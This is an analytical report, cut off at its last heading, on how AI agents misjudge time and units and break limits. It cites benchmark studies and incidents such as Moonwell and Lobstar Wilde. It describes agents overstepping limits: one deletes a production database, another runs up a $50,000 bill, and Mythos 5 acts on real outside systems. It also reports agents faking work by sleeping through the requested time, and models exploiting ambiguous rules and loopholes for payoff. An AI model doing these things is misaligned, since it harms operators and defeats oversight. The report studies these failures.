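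### No internal clock

A language model has no clock. It works from its context, which is the text of its instructions, the earlier messages and the tool results. Whether a second or a week passes between two messages, the model receives the same text unless something in it records the gap. It can determine the time only if the context supplies it, for example through a timestamp on each message or a tool that reads the clock.

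That information also goes out of date. Suppose an agent may make purchases until 3:00 p.m. It checks the clock at 2:00 p.m. and then starts a long search. When the search ends, the latest time in its context is still 2:00 p.m., so it has to check the clock again to know whether it may still buy anything.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models take such gaps into account. In each test conversation, the user asks again about something the agent has already looked up, and the agent can reuse the old result or call the tool again. A stock price goes out of date within minutes, while a published regulation may stay the same for years. The researchers varied the gap before the last question and asked people which choice was better, keeping the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

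The score was the average of how often a model called the tool when people thought it should and how often it refrained when people thought it should not. A model that guesses, or always does the same thing, scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, as one would expect when models can't see how much time has passed. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Most models called the tool more often when given timestamps, whether or not the information was old.

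Models may misjudge elapsed time because they rarely take it into account. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and fewer than one in six mentioned time at all. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training on the same kind of conversation produced large gains, though Cheng and colleagues tried this only with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

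Deadlines in a negotiation produced a similar result. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job contract. When the agents knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When each message also showed how much time was left, they reached one in 97 of 300 (32%). They were able to negotiate, since they reached a deal in at least 98% of cases when the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time.

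The experiment used a simulated clock that charged each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. An average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds, so they could have estimated the remaining time by counting words. Even with a countdown, two thirds of the negotiations ended without a deal. Sehgal and colleagues also found that telling the agents in words that time was short sometimes worked better than giving them the number of seconds. Part of the agents' difficulty was therefore in acting on the time they had left.

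In the newest study, *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents from late 2026 on 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research. They asked each agent to work for a set time, from one minute to 60 hours. All the agents could check a clock.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
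| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 4% | factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 63% | factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

On the shortest request for each task, Fable exceeded the requested duration 79% of the time, with a median run of 1.8 times that duration. If the request had been a cap on computing time, most of those runs would have broken it. On the longest requests, Fable stopped early 89% of the time.

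These figures don't show that Fable misjudged the time, because an agent can know that ten minutes have passed and stop because it considers the job finished. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, whatever time was requested. It followed the requested time more closely on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. A run of the requested length can be equally misleading, since the agent may not have been working throughout. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then put itself to sleep for a while.

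A separate experiment comes closer to measuring awareness of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to estimate how long a finished run had taken, then removed the clues about time from the record and asked again. The typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Even the most capable agents relied largely on their context to tell how much time had passed.

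### Deliveries that had not arrived

A wrong belief about time can also change what an agent does for days afterwards. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business. When they ordered stock, the supplier sent an expected delivery date. Several agents assumed the goods had arrived as soon as that date came, but they started work in the morning and the delivery might not come until later in the day. When they asked a helper program to fill the machine, it reported that the items were missing.

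The agents treated a date as an instant, although a delivery "on Tuesday" can come at any time that day. They could have waited for the e-mail announcing each delivery or checked the stock again in the afternoon. Instead, many of them invented a different explanation and acted on it.

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided in one run that the business had failed and "closed" it. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.
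- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It threatened legal action every day, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro believed that it was almost out of money when it still had about half of its starting balance.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer agents may no longer make this mistake. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage 20 machines and have to allow for delivery times, four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. That result also depends on the agents' choice of products, prices and visits to the machines, so it does not show how well they allowed for delivery times.

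One agent in the original experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It had given up on the business and done nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an e-mail about its delivery and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, and the machine started making sales.

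## Which known incidents were unit errors?

The vending machine agents lost only simulated money, but three incidents in 2026 cost real money. Only the one at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lender, was a unit error, though someone reading just the headlines could mistake the other two for unit errors as well. The Moonwell mistake was in software that an AI had helped to write, not in an action that an agent took.

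### Moonwell

Moonwell makes loans through programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Borrowers must put up collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. The programs get prices from an oracle, software that supplies outside data to a blockchain.

Moonwell accepts as collateral a token called cbETH, which represents a holding of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, plus the rewards it has earned. In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. To get the dollar price, the oracle had to multiply 1.12 by the price of ether in dollars. A new configuration left out this step, according to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. The lending programs therefore treated cbETH as worth $1.12.

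The change took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC on February 15, and automated traders began liquidating loans immediately, according to Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell*. Suppose a borrower had put up 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, for a loan of $10,000. At the false price, the collateral was valued at $11.20. Ignoring fees, a trader could pay $11.20 towards the loan and take all 10 tokens. The borrower would lose $22,000 in collateral but keep the $10,000, a net loss of $12,000. Moonwell would be left with $9,988.80 of unsecured debt.

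Traders took 1,096 cbETH this way. Other users put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH as if each token were worth $1.12. Moonwell's unrecoverable loans came to $1,779,045. This excludes borrowers' own losses, which Moonwell later put at about $2.68 million for some 181 people, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes industry news.

The collateral rule limits how much each user may borrow. The wrong price made this limit far too strict for users who had put up cbETH as collateral and far too loose for users who wanted to borrow it. Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the problem within four minutes and cut the cap on borrowing cbETH almost to zero. The liquidations continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

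### Did an AI write the Moonwell error?

The developer who submitted the faulty change credited Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and it passed Moonwell's governance vote with 99.1% in favour.

Pashov, a security auditor, drew public attention to the credit with a post that began "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code," which the news site ForkLog reproduced. Pashov later softened this criticism and acknowledged that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Pashov still faulted Moonwell for not testing the change rigorously enough.

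The softer version fits the evidence better. A co-author credit doesn't show who wrote which line. Rekt's list of the edits attributed to Claude doesn't include the missing multiplication, although Rekt concludes in the same article that "the AI made the error". One listed edit tests that the price is greater than zero, and a price of $1.12 passes that test. Claude therefore contributed to a change that contained a unit error, and neither Claude, Copilot nor the human reviewers flagged it. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy pointed out that Moonwell had no automated test for whether a price was plausible. Such a test could have caught the error regardless of who wrote it.

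Moonwell had suffered two other pricing failures since October 2025. One of them, in November, does not appear to have been the same missing multiplication, although Rekt describes it that way. After a hack at another platform, an oracle valued one token at an absurd 1,649,934 ether, but nothing in Rekt's description suggests that anyone confused ether with dollars.

A much smaller pricing error can also set off large liquidations. In March 2026 Aave, another lending platform, priced a token 2.85% too low, which led to about $26 million in liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). The firm Chaos Labs traced the error to a stored exchange rate that did not match its timestamp. This resembles a time error, but it arose in ordinary pricing software, not in an agent's reasoning.

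### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a Twitter account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its developer put $50,000 in the wallet and told the agent to do whatever it wanted. Strangers created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When people begged it for money, the agent would often buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to them and post a mocking comment.

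In February 2026 a stranger asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent was asked for about $320 and sent about 52 million tokens, worth roughly $450,000.

Press reports attributed the transfer to a decimal error, meaning that the agent had chosen a sensible amount and put the decimal point in the wrong place. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, who writes as pashpashpash, gives a different explanation:

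1. A tool call with a name of more than 200 characters made the conversation unusable. The model's provider rejected every further request, so the agent could not save a summary first.
2. The developer started a new session. The agent's files survived, but it had never written its token balance to a file.
3. The agent read its old conversations and resumed its habit of giving tokens away. It did not pick up the fact that it already held millions of them.
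4. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for the stranger, checked its wallet and saw 52 million. It took these for the tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about the transfer:

| What happened | If the agent misplaced a decimal point | If it took its balance for its purchase |
|---|---|---|
| It sent every token in the wallet | A coincidence | Expected |
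| It sent about 1,500 times the value of its purchase | The factor should be 10, 100, 1,000 or another power of ten | Any factor is possible |

The factor of 1,500 is rough, because the token's price moved quickly and both dollar figures are approximate, so the true factor could have been 1,000. The match with the full balance is stronger evidence against a misplaced decimal point, since the error would have had to produce exactly that number.

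The developer also had access to the agent's conversations and files, while outsiders could see little more than the transfer and the agent's posts. The account still comes from one person with a stake in the project, who inferred the agent's beliefs from its actions. But it explains more of the evidence than a decimal error does, and is the better-supported explanation.

On this account, the transfer was not a unit error. The figure of 52 million was correct and in the right unit. The agent mistook one quantity of tokens for another, so a label saying "tokens" would not have helped. The transfer did not break a spending limit either, because the developer had not set one.

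If the agent had meant to give away everything, it would have had no reason to buy another $300 worth of tokens first. Two other details in the same account could suggest a motive. The agent had read Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which pashpashpash describes as a book about why excess wealth must be squandered, and it laughed when it learned of the loss.

### The accounting agent's $50,000 bill

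The third case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) publicized it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. A financial company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change the company's billing databases.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays how the agent came across a corrupted null, a marker that a database uses for a missing value. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help. It made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, or at least four a second, at an average cost of about $3.30 each. It also disrupted live transactions.

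The agent did not mistake one unit for another, although the incident involved a sum in dollars and a faulty value in a ledger. The account does not suggest a bad goal either, since the agent was trying to fix the record, which was its job. No attacker was involved. Churchill blames the company for not telling the agent when to stop. If the agent had no spending limit, the $50,000 was an unwanted cost but not a limit violation.

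Churchill doesn't say whether the agent could see what its calls cost. An agent without a running total can overspend without misreading anything, just as an agent without a clock can miss a deadline.

### What incident databases record

One way to look for agents that confused currencies, doses or time zones is to search databases of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one that collects news reports and uses AI to summarise them. Its entries are useful for finding cases but much less reliable for identifying their causes.

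The entry on Lobstar Wilde, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, attributes the loss to the agent "misinterpreting a request for a small donation". According to the developer, the agent understood the request but misread its own wallet. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) uses nearly the same wording for a very different event. It reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wiped a rental software company's database and backups after "misinterpreting a routine task", which caused a 30-hour outage. An entry could use the same wording for an agent that read a dose in milligrams as grams, and a search for "unit error" would miss it.

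*AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* counts the case as an AI incident because an AI was credited as co-author, while accepting that a human could have made the same mistake. The title goes further than the evidence by calling the error AI-generated, since it is uncertain who wrote the faulty line. No agent was acting in this case, but a count of unit errors by AI agents based on such titles would include it.

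The entries on Moonwell and Lobstar Wilde have labels for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, which is "Economic/Property" in both. No label distinguishes a wrong unit from a forgotten balance, so a researcher has to read the original account of each case, if a developer or company has published one. An outsider can check very little in a case like the accounting agent, where the company is anonymous.

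### Why press reports cannot give a rate

To calculate how often agents make unit errors, one would need to know how many payments, bookings or prescriptions they handled. Calculating the share of limit violations that comes from unit errors would require a count of all violations, including unreported ones. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, collected 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Such a collection shows that this harm occurs, but estimating how often would also require the number of tasks that went well.

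News coverage also favours large, public errors. A $450,000 transfer to a stranger on Twitter makes a good story, and anyone can see it on a public blockchain. A customer who receives 42 cents instead of $42 will probably complain only to the shop. A bank or hospital may correct a mistake privately, and if a check blocks a bad payment, there is no loss to report.

Selective press coverage can make unit errors seem more or less common than they are. Suppose agents commit 10,000 violations in a year, of which 1,000 (10%) are unit errors. If the press reports 1% of the unit errors and 0.1% of the other violations, it will cover 10 unit errors and 9 others, and unit errors will seem to cause more than half of all violations. If the rates are reversed, it will cover 1 unit error and 90 others, and unit errors will seem to cause about 1%.

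Collecting more articles does not solve this, because they pass through the same filter and may also describe the same event. Mandiant, Pogorelec and Churchill all cover the accounting agent, so their three publications count as one incident.

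## How often do unit and time errors appear in tests of agents?

No published test of agents appears to count unit errors or time errors separately. Researchers usually group them with other mistakes, and several of the closest figures measure something else. Tests could give an error rate, unlike incident reports, because test designers know how many tasks they set.

### Office tasks

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Agent-Diff*. They gave nine models 224 tasks in copies of four office programs: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. After each run, software compared the program's data with the data from before the run. The agent failed if it had not made the right changes or had changed anything else.

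Pysklo and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, check 4,032 records of runs for 31 kinds of error. One kind covers wrong date calculations and confusion between past and future or between time zones. Another covers "unit confusion", but also off-by-one errors and mistakes in adding up or sorting.

The paper doesn't give a figure for either kind. It groups them with 14 others under "reasoning failures", such as forgetting an earlier step, misunderstanding the word "not", or getting stuck in a loop. Reasoning failures appeared in 53.6% of the 3,955 usable records, ranging from 32.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 86.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Time errors could account for very few of these or for a large share. Some time errors may not be included in the 53.6%, because the paper classes a made-up timestamp as a "parameter error". The figure also includes runs in which the agent corrected its mistake.

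Half of the records came from runs where the agent had the program's documentation, and reasoning failures were 25.9 percentage points less common in those runs. Many reasoning failures may therefore have happened because the agent did not know how the program worked, which could include what format or unit it expected.

Without documentation, the nine models scored lowest on Box, averaging 64.2 out of 100, compared with 68.5 on Calendar, 71.4 on Linear and 72.6 on Slack. This is rough evidence that dates and time zones were not the agents' main difficulty, since otherwise Calendar should have been the hardest program. Results varied by model, with Gemini 3 Flash doing much worse on Calendar than on Box and DeepSeek-V3.2 doing better.

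Calendar tasks can also fail without a time error. Pysklo and colleagues describe one case in which the agent planned to delete an old calendar but never did, and another in which it searched more than 60 calendars one by one until it ran out of steps.

### Tasks that were too short

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 planning problems, such as delivery routes, staff shifts and investments. The models had to answer in a single response without tools, so they were not working as agents. Software checked every limit and found 4,314 violations in 1,200 answers.

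About a third of the violations, 1,412, were in project planning. In these problems, the model chooses when each task starts and finishes, and tries to complete the project as early as possible. The most common violation was "duration too short", meaning the model gave a task fewer periods than it needed. Tso and colleagues don't say exactly how many of the 1,412 were of this type.

According to Tso and colleagues, the models consistently misunderstood how durations worked in these problems. These errors don't clearly fit this report's definition of a time error, because the models had no clock to read and there is no evidence that they confused one unit of time with another.

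The models and the checking software may have counted periods differently. Suppose a task needs three periods and starts in period 1. A model that counts the finishing period as a working period will end the task in period 3. If the software subtracts the start from the finish, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 and reports that the task is too short. This would explain why the error appeared in all six models and on nearly all the problems. It would also resemble a mix-up between cents and dollars, since the same number would be interpreted in two ways. Tso and colleagues did not test this explanation, and there is at least one other. The models may have shortened the tasks because doing so makes the project finish earlier, which is what they had to achieve.

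The number of violations is also higher than the number of misunderstandings. Only 120 of the answers were about project planning, and 10 of those met every limit, so the 1,412 violations came from at most 110 answers, or about 13 per answer. A model that misunderstands the rule once and applies it to 13 tasks commits 13 violations.

Violations that resemble overspending or missing a deadline were much less common. Problems about where to open facilities had 79 violations, mostly from going over budget, and 29 deliveries fell outside a customer's time window. Tso and colleagues attribute the first group to opening slightly too many facilities and the second to ignoring the time windows, and attribute neither to misreading a unit.

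Tso and colleagues did find some real unit errors elsewhere. Each model also had to state how good its solution was, and Gemini 3 Pro got the scale wrong for several investment portfolios. In one case it gave a return of 105.7 instead of 0.1057. They say the model used percentages instead of decimals, but 0.1057 is 10.57%, so that mistake would explain a factor of 100, not 1,000. The model may have given the return as an amount of money instead of a rate. In the worst case, its figure was 100,000 times too large.

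These errors did not break any limits, because the software calculated the return itself. They would matter for an agent that relied on its own figures to decide whether it was still within a limit.

### Wrong values in tool calls

A unit error in a tool call usually looks like an ordinary wrong value. For example, the agent chooses the right tool and the right argument but enters 42 instead of 4200. Three studies classify faults in tool-call arguments, and each covers a different part of the process.

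*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a system for producing tests, in which a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, writes a scenario and the tool calls that a good agent should make. According to a second model that graded these calls, wrong values were by far the most common fault. They were the main problem in 223 of 391 records, compared with 31 for wrong data types and 11 for wrong argument names. These figures count faults in the tests, not mistakes that agents made while doing a task.

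The seven sets of tools in the study covered tasks such as drawing, web browsing and file storage, but not payments or bookings. When a scenario implied that a database should keep something only temporarily, the call often left out the expiry time. The database would then keep the data indefinitely, but the cause would be a missing time limit rather than a misread one.

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied the software that connects a model to the programs it uses. They collected 335 confirmed failures from 40 open-source agents that work by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In one of their 11 categories, the model's call fits the schema, but the connecting software changes what a value means before executing the call. Ten of the 40 agents had failures of this kind, averaging 1.7 each, or about 17 failures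 in total (5% of the 335).

None of the three examples is a unit error. In one, the model asked to scroll 200 pixels and the software scrolled 500, which is the wrong quantity in the right unit. In another, the software sent a placeholder without filling it in, and in the third it padded a short search query with irrelevant text.

The share of unit errors could be higher than 5%, because similar faults can appear in other categories. One agent's software always reported a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. On a screen twice as wide and twice as high, a click meant for the centre would land halfway between the centre and the top left corner. Shao and colleagues classify this as missing information about the screen, but it is close to a unit error because the model and the screen use different scales.

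Another of their categories, "temporal feedback mismatch", covers about 11 failures in which the software reported success before the screen had finished updating, so the agent acted on an old picture. These are not time errors in the sense used here.

How Shao and colleagues collected the failures also affects these shares. They confirmed 99 from bug reports, then searched the other agents for the same faults, which brought the total to 335. They excluded reports that blamed ambiguous user instructions. If someone told an agent to "keep it under 100" and it assumed the wrong currency, a report of that error could have been excluded.

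Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted faulty arguments into five categories, using records from ToolLLaMA, an older open model. Unit errors don't have a category of their own. An agent that has to refund $42 through a tool that counts in cents could make mistakes that belong in three different ones:

| Mistake | Category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the currency | Missing information | The tool rejects the call or assumes a currency |
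| Sends "$42" as text | Specification mismatch | The tool rejects the call |
| Sends 42 | Task deviation | The tool refunds 42 cents |

The other two categories are for made-up argument names and extra arguments that the user didn't ask for. Wrong times belong under task deviation, which covers values that are valid for the tool but don't match the request. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tool that needs a country code. The tool rejects "Australia", which alerts the agent to the mistake, but it accepts "US" and returns results for the wrong country.

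Xiong and colleagues also changed the inputs in 15 ways to see which changes cause faults. None of the changes converts a value to another unit, but two could hide a unit. One removes the descriptions of a tool's arguments. The refund tool in Glama's directory, for example, has its unit, cents, in such a description. The other replaces the labels in a tool's results with names like "Object_1", so a label such as "price_in_cents" would lose its unit.

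### Limits without money or clocks

Agents also break many limits that have nothing to do with money or time. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, tested nine models on 200 tasks, each with an average of seven kinds of limit. There were 12 kinds in all:

| Group | What the limits restrict |
|---|---|
| Resources | Number of exchanges, total number of tool calls, number of calls to particular tools |
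| Behaviour | Order of calls, calls that must go together, number of simultaneous calls |
| Tools | Available tools and arguments, required arguments, data types |
| Final answer | Length, format, content |

Every model broke at least one limit in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. The most common violations were of limits on resources and on the final answer. A model that makes an eleventh tool call when the maximum is ten breaks a limit without making a unit error. Ye and colleagues suspect that models learn to disregard caps on the number of calls because training rewards them for finishing tasks by trial and error.

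These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would exceed a dollar cap or miss a deadline, because they come from tasks that deliberately combine many restrictions, while an ordinary refund might have only one.

When Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering, they sometimes changed values that the user had specified. They could also change correct values while fixing a mistake. Reasoning seems to help models convert units, but it also gives them more opportunities to change a number they should have left alone.

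In this test, software told the model whenever it broke a limit. Claude Opus 4.6 then corrected 65% of its violations, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. If the software misses a unit error, the agent gets no such message, so it has less reason to look for a mistake.

### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

A tool can accept a wrong value if it has the right format. In one run from *Agent-Diff*, a model had to create a task with high priority in Linear. Linear rejected the word HIGH because the priority must be a whole number. The model then guessed 3, but the number for high priority is 2. A test that checks only the format of a call would accept the 3. *Agent-Diff* caught the mistake because it compares the resulting data with the expected result.

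Most test tasks also give the model few units to confuse. In a sample problem from *ConstraintBench*, all costs are in dollars and all distances are in "distance units", so the model can make arithmetic mistakes but never has to convert anything. None of the four programs in *Agent-Diff* handles payments, and the limits in *CCTU* involve no currencies.

Calendar tasks are more revealing because the agent has to turn everyday language into exact times. One task in *Agent-Diff* calls for an event "this Saturday at midnight", which could mean the start of Saturday or the end of it, 24 hours later. Grading the task requires an answer key that specifies one of the two.

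A model often writes that answer key. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks and expected results for *Agent-Diff*, and people then reviewed them. If the model that writes the key and the model that takes the test both choose the end of Saturday, the test will count that as correct, even if most users would mean the start. Reviewers may catch such cases, but only if they notice that the wording is ambiguous.

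The same problem affects the classification of errors. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models tested, also labelled the errors of all nine. It compared each run with the best run on the same task, so it could easily miss an error that the best run also contained.

Karumuri and colleagues tried to address this concern by having Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a model from another company, regrade their records. It found imperfect values in 252 records, compared with 240 for the original grader. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's models, but two models can misread a unit in the same way. Karumuri and colleagues did not compare the grades with human judgements. *ConstraintBench* is less exposed to such errors because ordinary software checks the answers, although that software must also interpret durations and units as intended.

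### Estimating the rate

Without a direct count, the rate can be estimated by multiplying four numbers:

rate = *u* × *m* × *f* × *n*

Here *u* is the share of tasks with an unfamiliar unit or time format, and *m* is the chance that the agent misreads it. *f* is the chance that the misreading would make the action break the limit, and *n* is the chance that no check stops the action. The table gives an example with invented values.

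| Step | Invented value | Tasks left out of 10,000 | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has an unfamiliar unit | 10% | 1,000 | None |
| The agent misreads it | 3% | 30 | Indirect, from short questions |
| The error falls on the forbidden side | 50% | 15 | None |
| No check stops it | 80% | 12 | None |

The estimate is 12 violations in 10,000 tasks, or 0.12%. Of the four inputs, only the chance of misreading has published data. In Atta-Duncan's word problems with converted units, the models answered between 0.1% and 30% of the questions incorrectly. Using these values and leaving the other three inputs unchanged gives estimates from 0.004% to 1.2%, a 300-fold range. Those questions were much simpler than most agent tasks, and not every wrong answer was a unit error.

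The 50% is reasonable if errors are equally likely in both directions and large enough to cross the limit. Mistaking cents for dollars changes an amount by a factor of 100, which is often enough to cross a cap. A time zone error may be much less likely to matter. For example, if an agent is allowed to buy tickets for 24 hours but thinks the deadline is an hour later than it is, it will buy for 25 hours. If it spreads its purchases evenly, only 4% of them will be late.

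The chance that no check stops the error depends on the operator. It is close to zero for a shop that checks every payment in the right unit, but could be close to 100% for the shop in the $42 refund example, where the check and the payment system used different units. An average across the two shops would not be accurate for either. The formula also leaves out cases where someone entered the limit itself in the wrong unit.

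Operators could measure some of these numbers themselves. They could count how many past tasks involve more than one unit, and send deliberately wrong amounts to a test version of their payment system to see which get through.

The estimate also suggests that ordinary tests may be too small. If the true rate were 0.12%, a model would have about a three in four chance of completing 224 tasks, the number in *Agent-Diff*, without such a violation. A test would need about 2,500 tasks to have a 95% chance of showing at least one. If every task contained an unfamiliar unit, the rate would rise to 1.2% and about 250 tasks would be enough, so a test designed for this purpose would not have to be much larger than existing ones.

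The share of limit violations caused by unit errors would still depend on how often agents break limits for other reasons. If agents broke limits for other reasons in 1% of tasks and because of unit errors in 0.12%, unit errors would account for about 11% of all violations. If the rate for other reasons were 10%, the share would be about 1%.

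## How can a unit error be told apart from a misaligned goal?

An agent can make the same tool call whether it refunds $4,200 by mistake or on purpose, so an investigator has to look at many errors together or rerun the task with something changed. The table lists four tests and the result each cause should produce.

| Test | Misread unit | Goal-driven violation |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the actual value by the intended one | A known factor, such as 100, 1,000, 2.2 or an exchange rate | Whatever value serves the goal |
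| Compare the direction of many errors | Some values too high, others too low | Nearly all on the side that helps the agent's objective |
| Run the task again with every unit spelled out | The error stops | The violation continues |
| Run the task again with the limit restated | The error stops if the new wording makes the unit clear | The violation continues |

All four tests can mislead.

### Size and direction

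An agent that wants to placate a customer will probably pay what the customer demands. If the demand is $4,200, the ratio is 100, and the refund looks like a confusion of cents and dollars. A long list of conversion factors also produces matches by chance. Suppose an investigator has 20 factors between 0.001 and 1,000 and accepts any ratio within 5% of one of them. If the ratios were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about one in seven would match. Errors involving exchange rates close to 1 are especially hard to recognise. An agent that mistakes euros for dollars at a rate of 1.18 overspends by 18%, but an agent that deliberately books a slightly better hotel room could overspend by the same amount.

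Some unit errors leave no conversion factor between the intended and actual amounts. For example, an agent with a $100 limit might wrongly judge 10,400 cents to be under the limit and pay $104, the amount it intended. Checking for a conversion factor also requires accurate figures, which were lacking for the disputed Lobstar Wilde transfer.

The direction of the errors is more informative, provided that the errors are independent. If ten errors were each equally likely to help or hinder the agent's objective, the chance that all ten would help it is 1 in 1,024. But an agent that misreads the unit of one refund tool will overpay every time it uses that tool, so ten such refunds count as one error. The investigator therefore needs errors from several tools, some that use cents and others that use dollars.

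Looking only at violations is also a mistake, because a $42 refund issued as $4,200 exceeds a maximum but one issued as 42 cents does not. Even accidental errors will therefore seem biased towards spending more.

### Running the task again

Goal-driven violations often stop when someone restates the limit, although they would be expected to continue. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared only in an internal document, and in 4.7% when the user stated it in the request.

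The models had usually seen the rule in the document. In a second set of runs, with added pressure to finish, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule's text had appeared in a tool result. Missing information therefore did not cause many of the violations that moving the rule into the request prevented. If restating a limit stops the violation, an investigator still can't conclude that the agent had misunderstood the limit.

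The position of the reminder matters too. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models acted on real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic replayed part of one record from Claude Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

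Spelling out the unit can also stop an agent with a misaligned goal, because the agent can no longer use an unclear unit as an excuse. It won't stop a wrong conversion like the one in the yen refund. A better test compares two reminders of equal length in the same place, one that names the unit and one that repeats the limit in its original words. If only the first prevents the breach, the unclear unit played a part, though the agent may only have used it as an excuse.

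### Convenient misreadings

The two causes can also combine. Suppose a user in New York tells an agent to book a London hotel room for under 100, and the only available room costs £95, or about $125. The user almost certainly meant dollars. An agent under pressure to complete the booking may read the limit as pounds because doing so lets it finish.

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) measured how models exploit loopholes, using ambiguous words instead of units. They told a model to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

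In another experiment, models had to apply a card game rule that could mean two things because it combined "and" with "or". Every question had a twin with the two payoffs swapped. A model that always read the rule the same way would average 50 out of 100, because it would get the higher payoff in one version and the lower payoff in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models scored above 50, so their reading of the rule depended partly on the payoff. They nearly always applied the rule correctly when it had only one meaning.

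These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the method would also work for unit errors. A researcher could ask the agent what "under 100" means when nothing depends on the answer, then give it two versions of the booking, one where it is convenient to read the limit in pounds and one where it is convenient to read it in dollars. An agent that is honestly mistaken about the unit should interpret the limit the same way in all three cases.

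Anthropic found a related pattern, which it calls biased reasoning, in Mythos 5. The model kept writing that the systems it was dealing with were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The original model clearly described the results as real at only about 1% of its steps. It described them as part of the simulation at 72% and did not address the question at 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not have to. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so neither "mistake" nor "deliberate violation" describes the case well.

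### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

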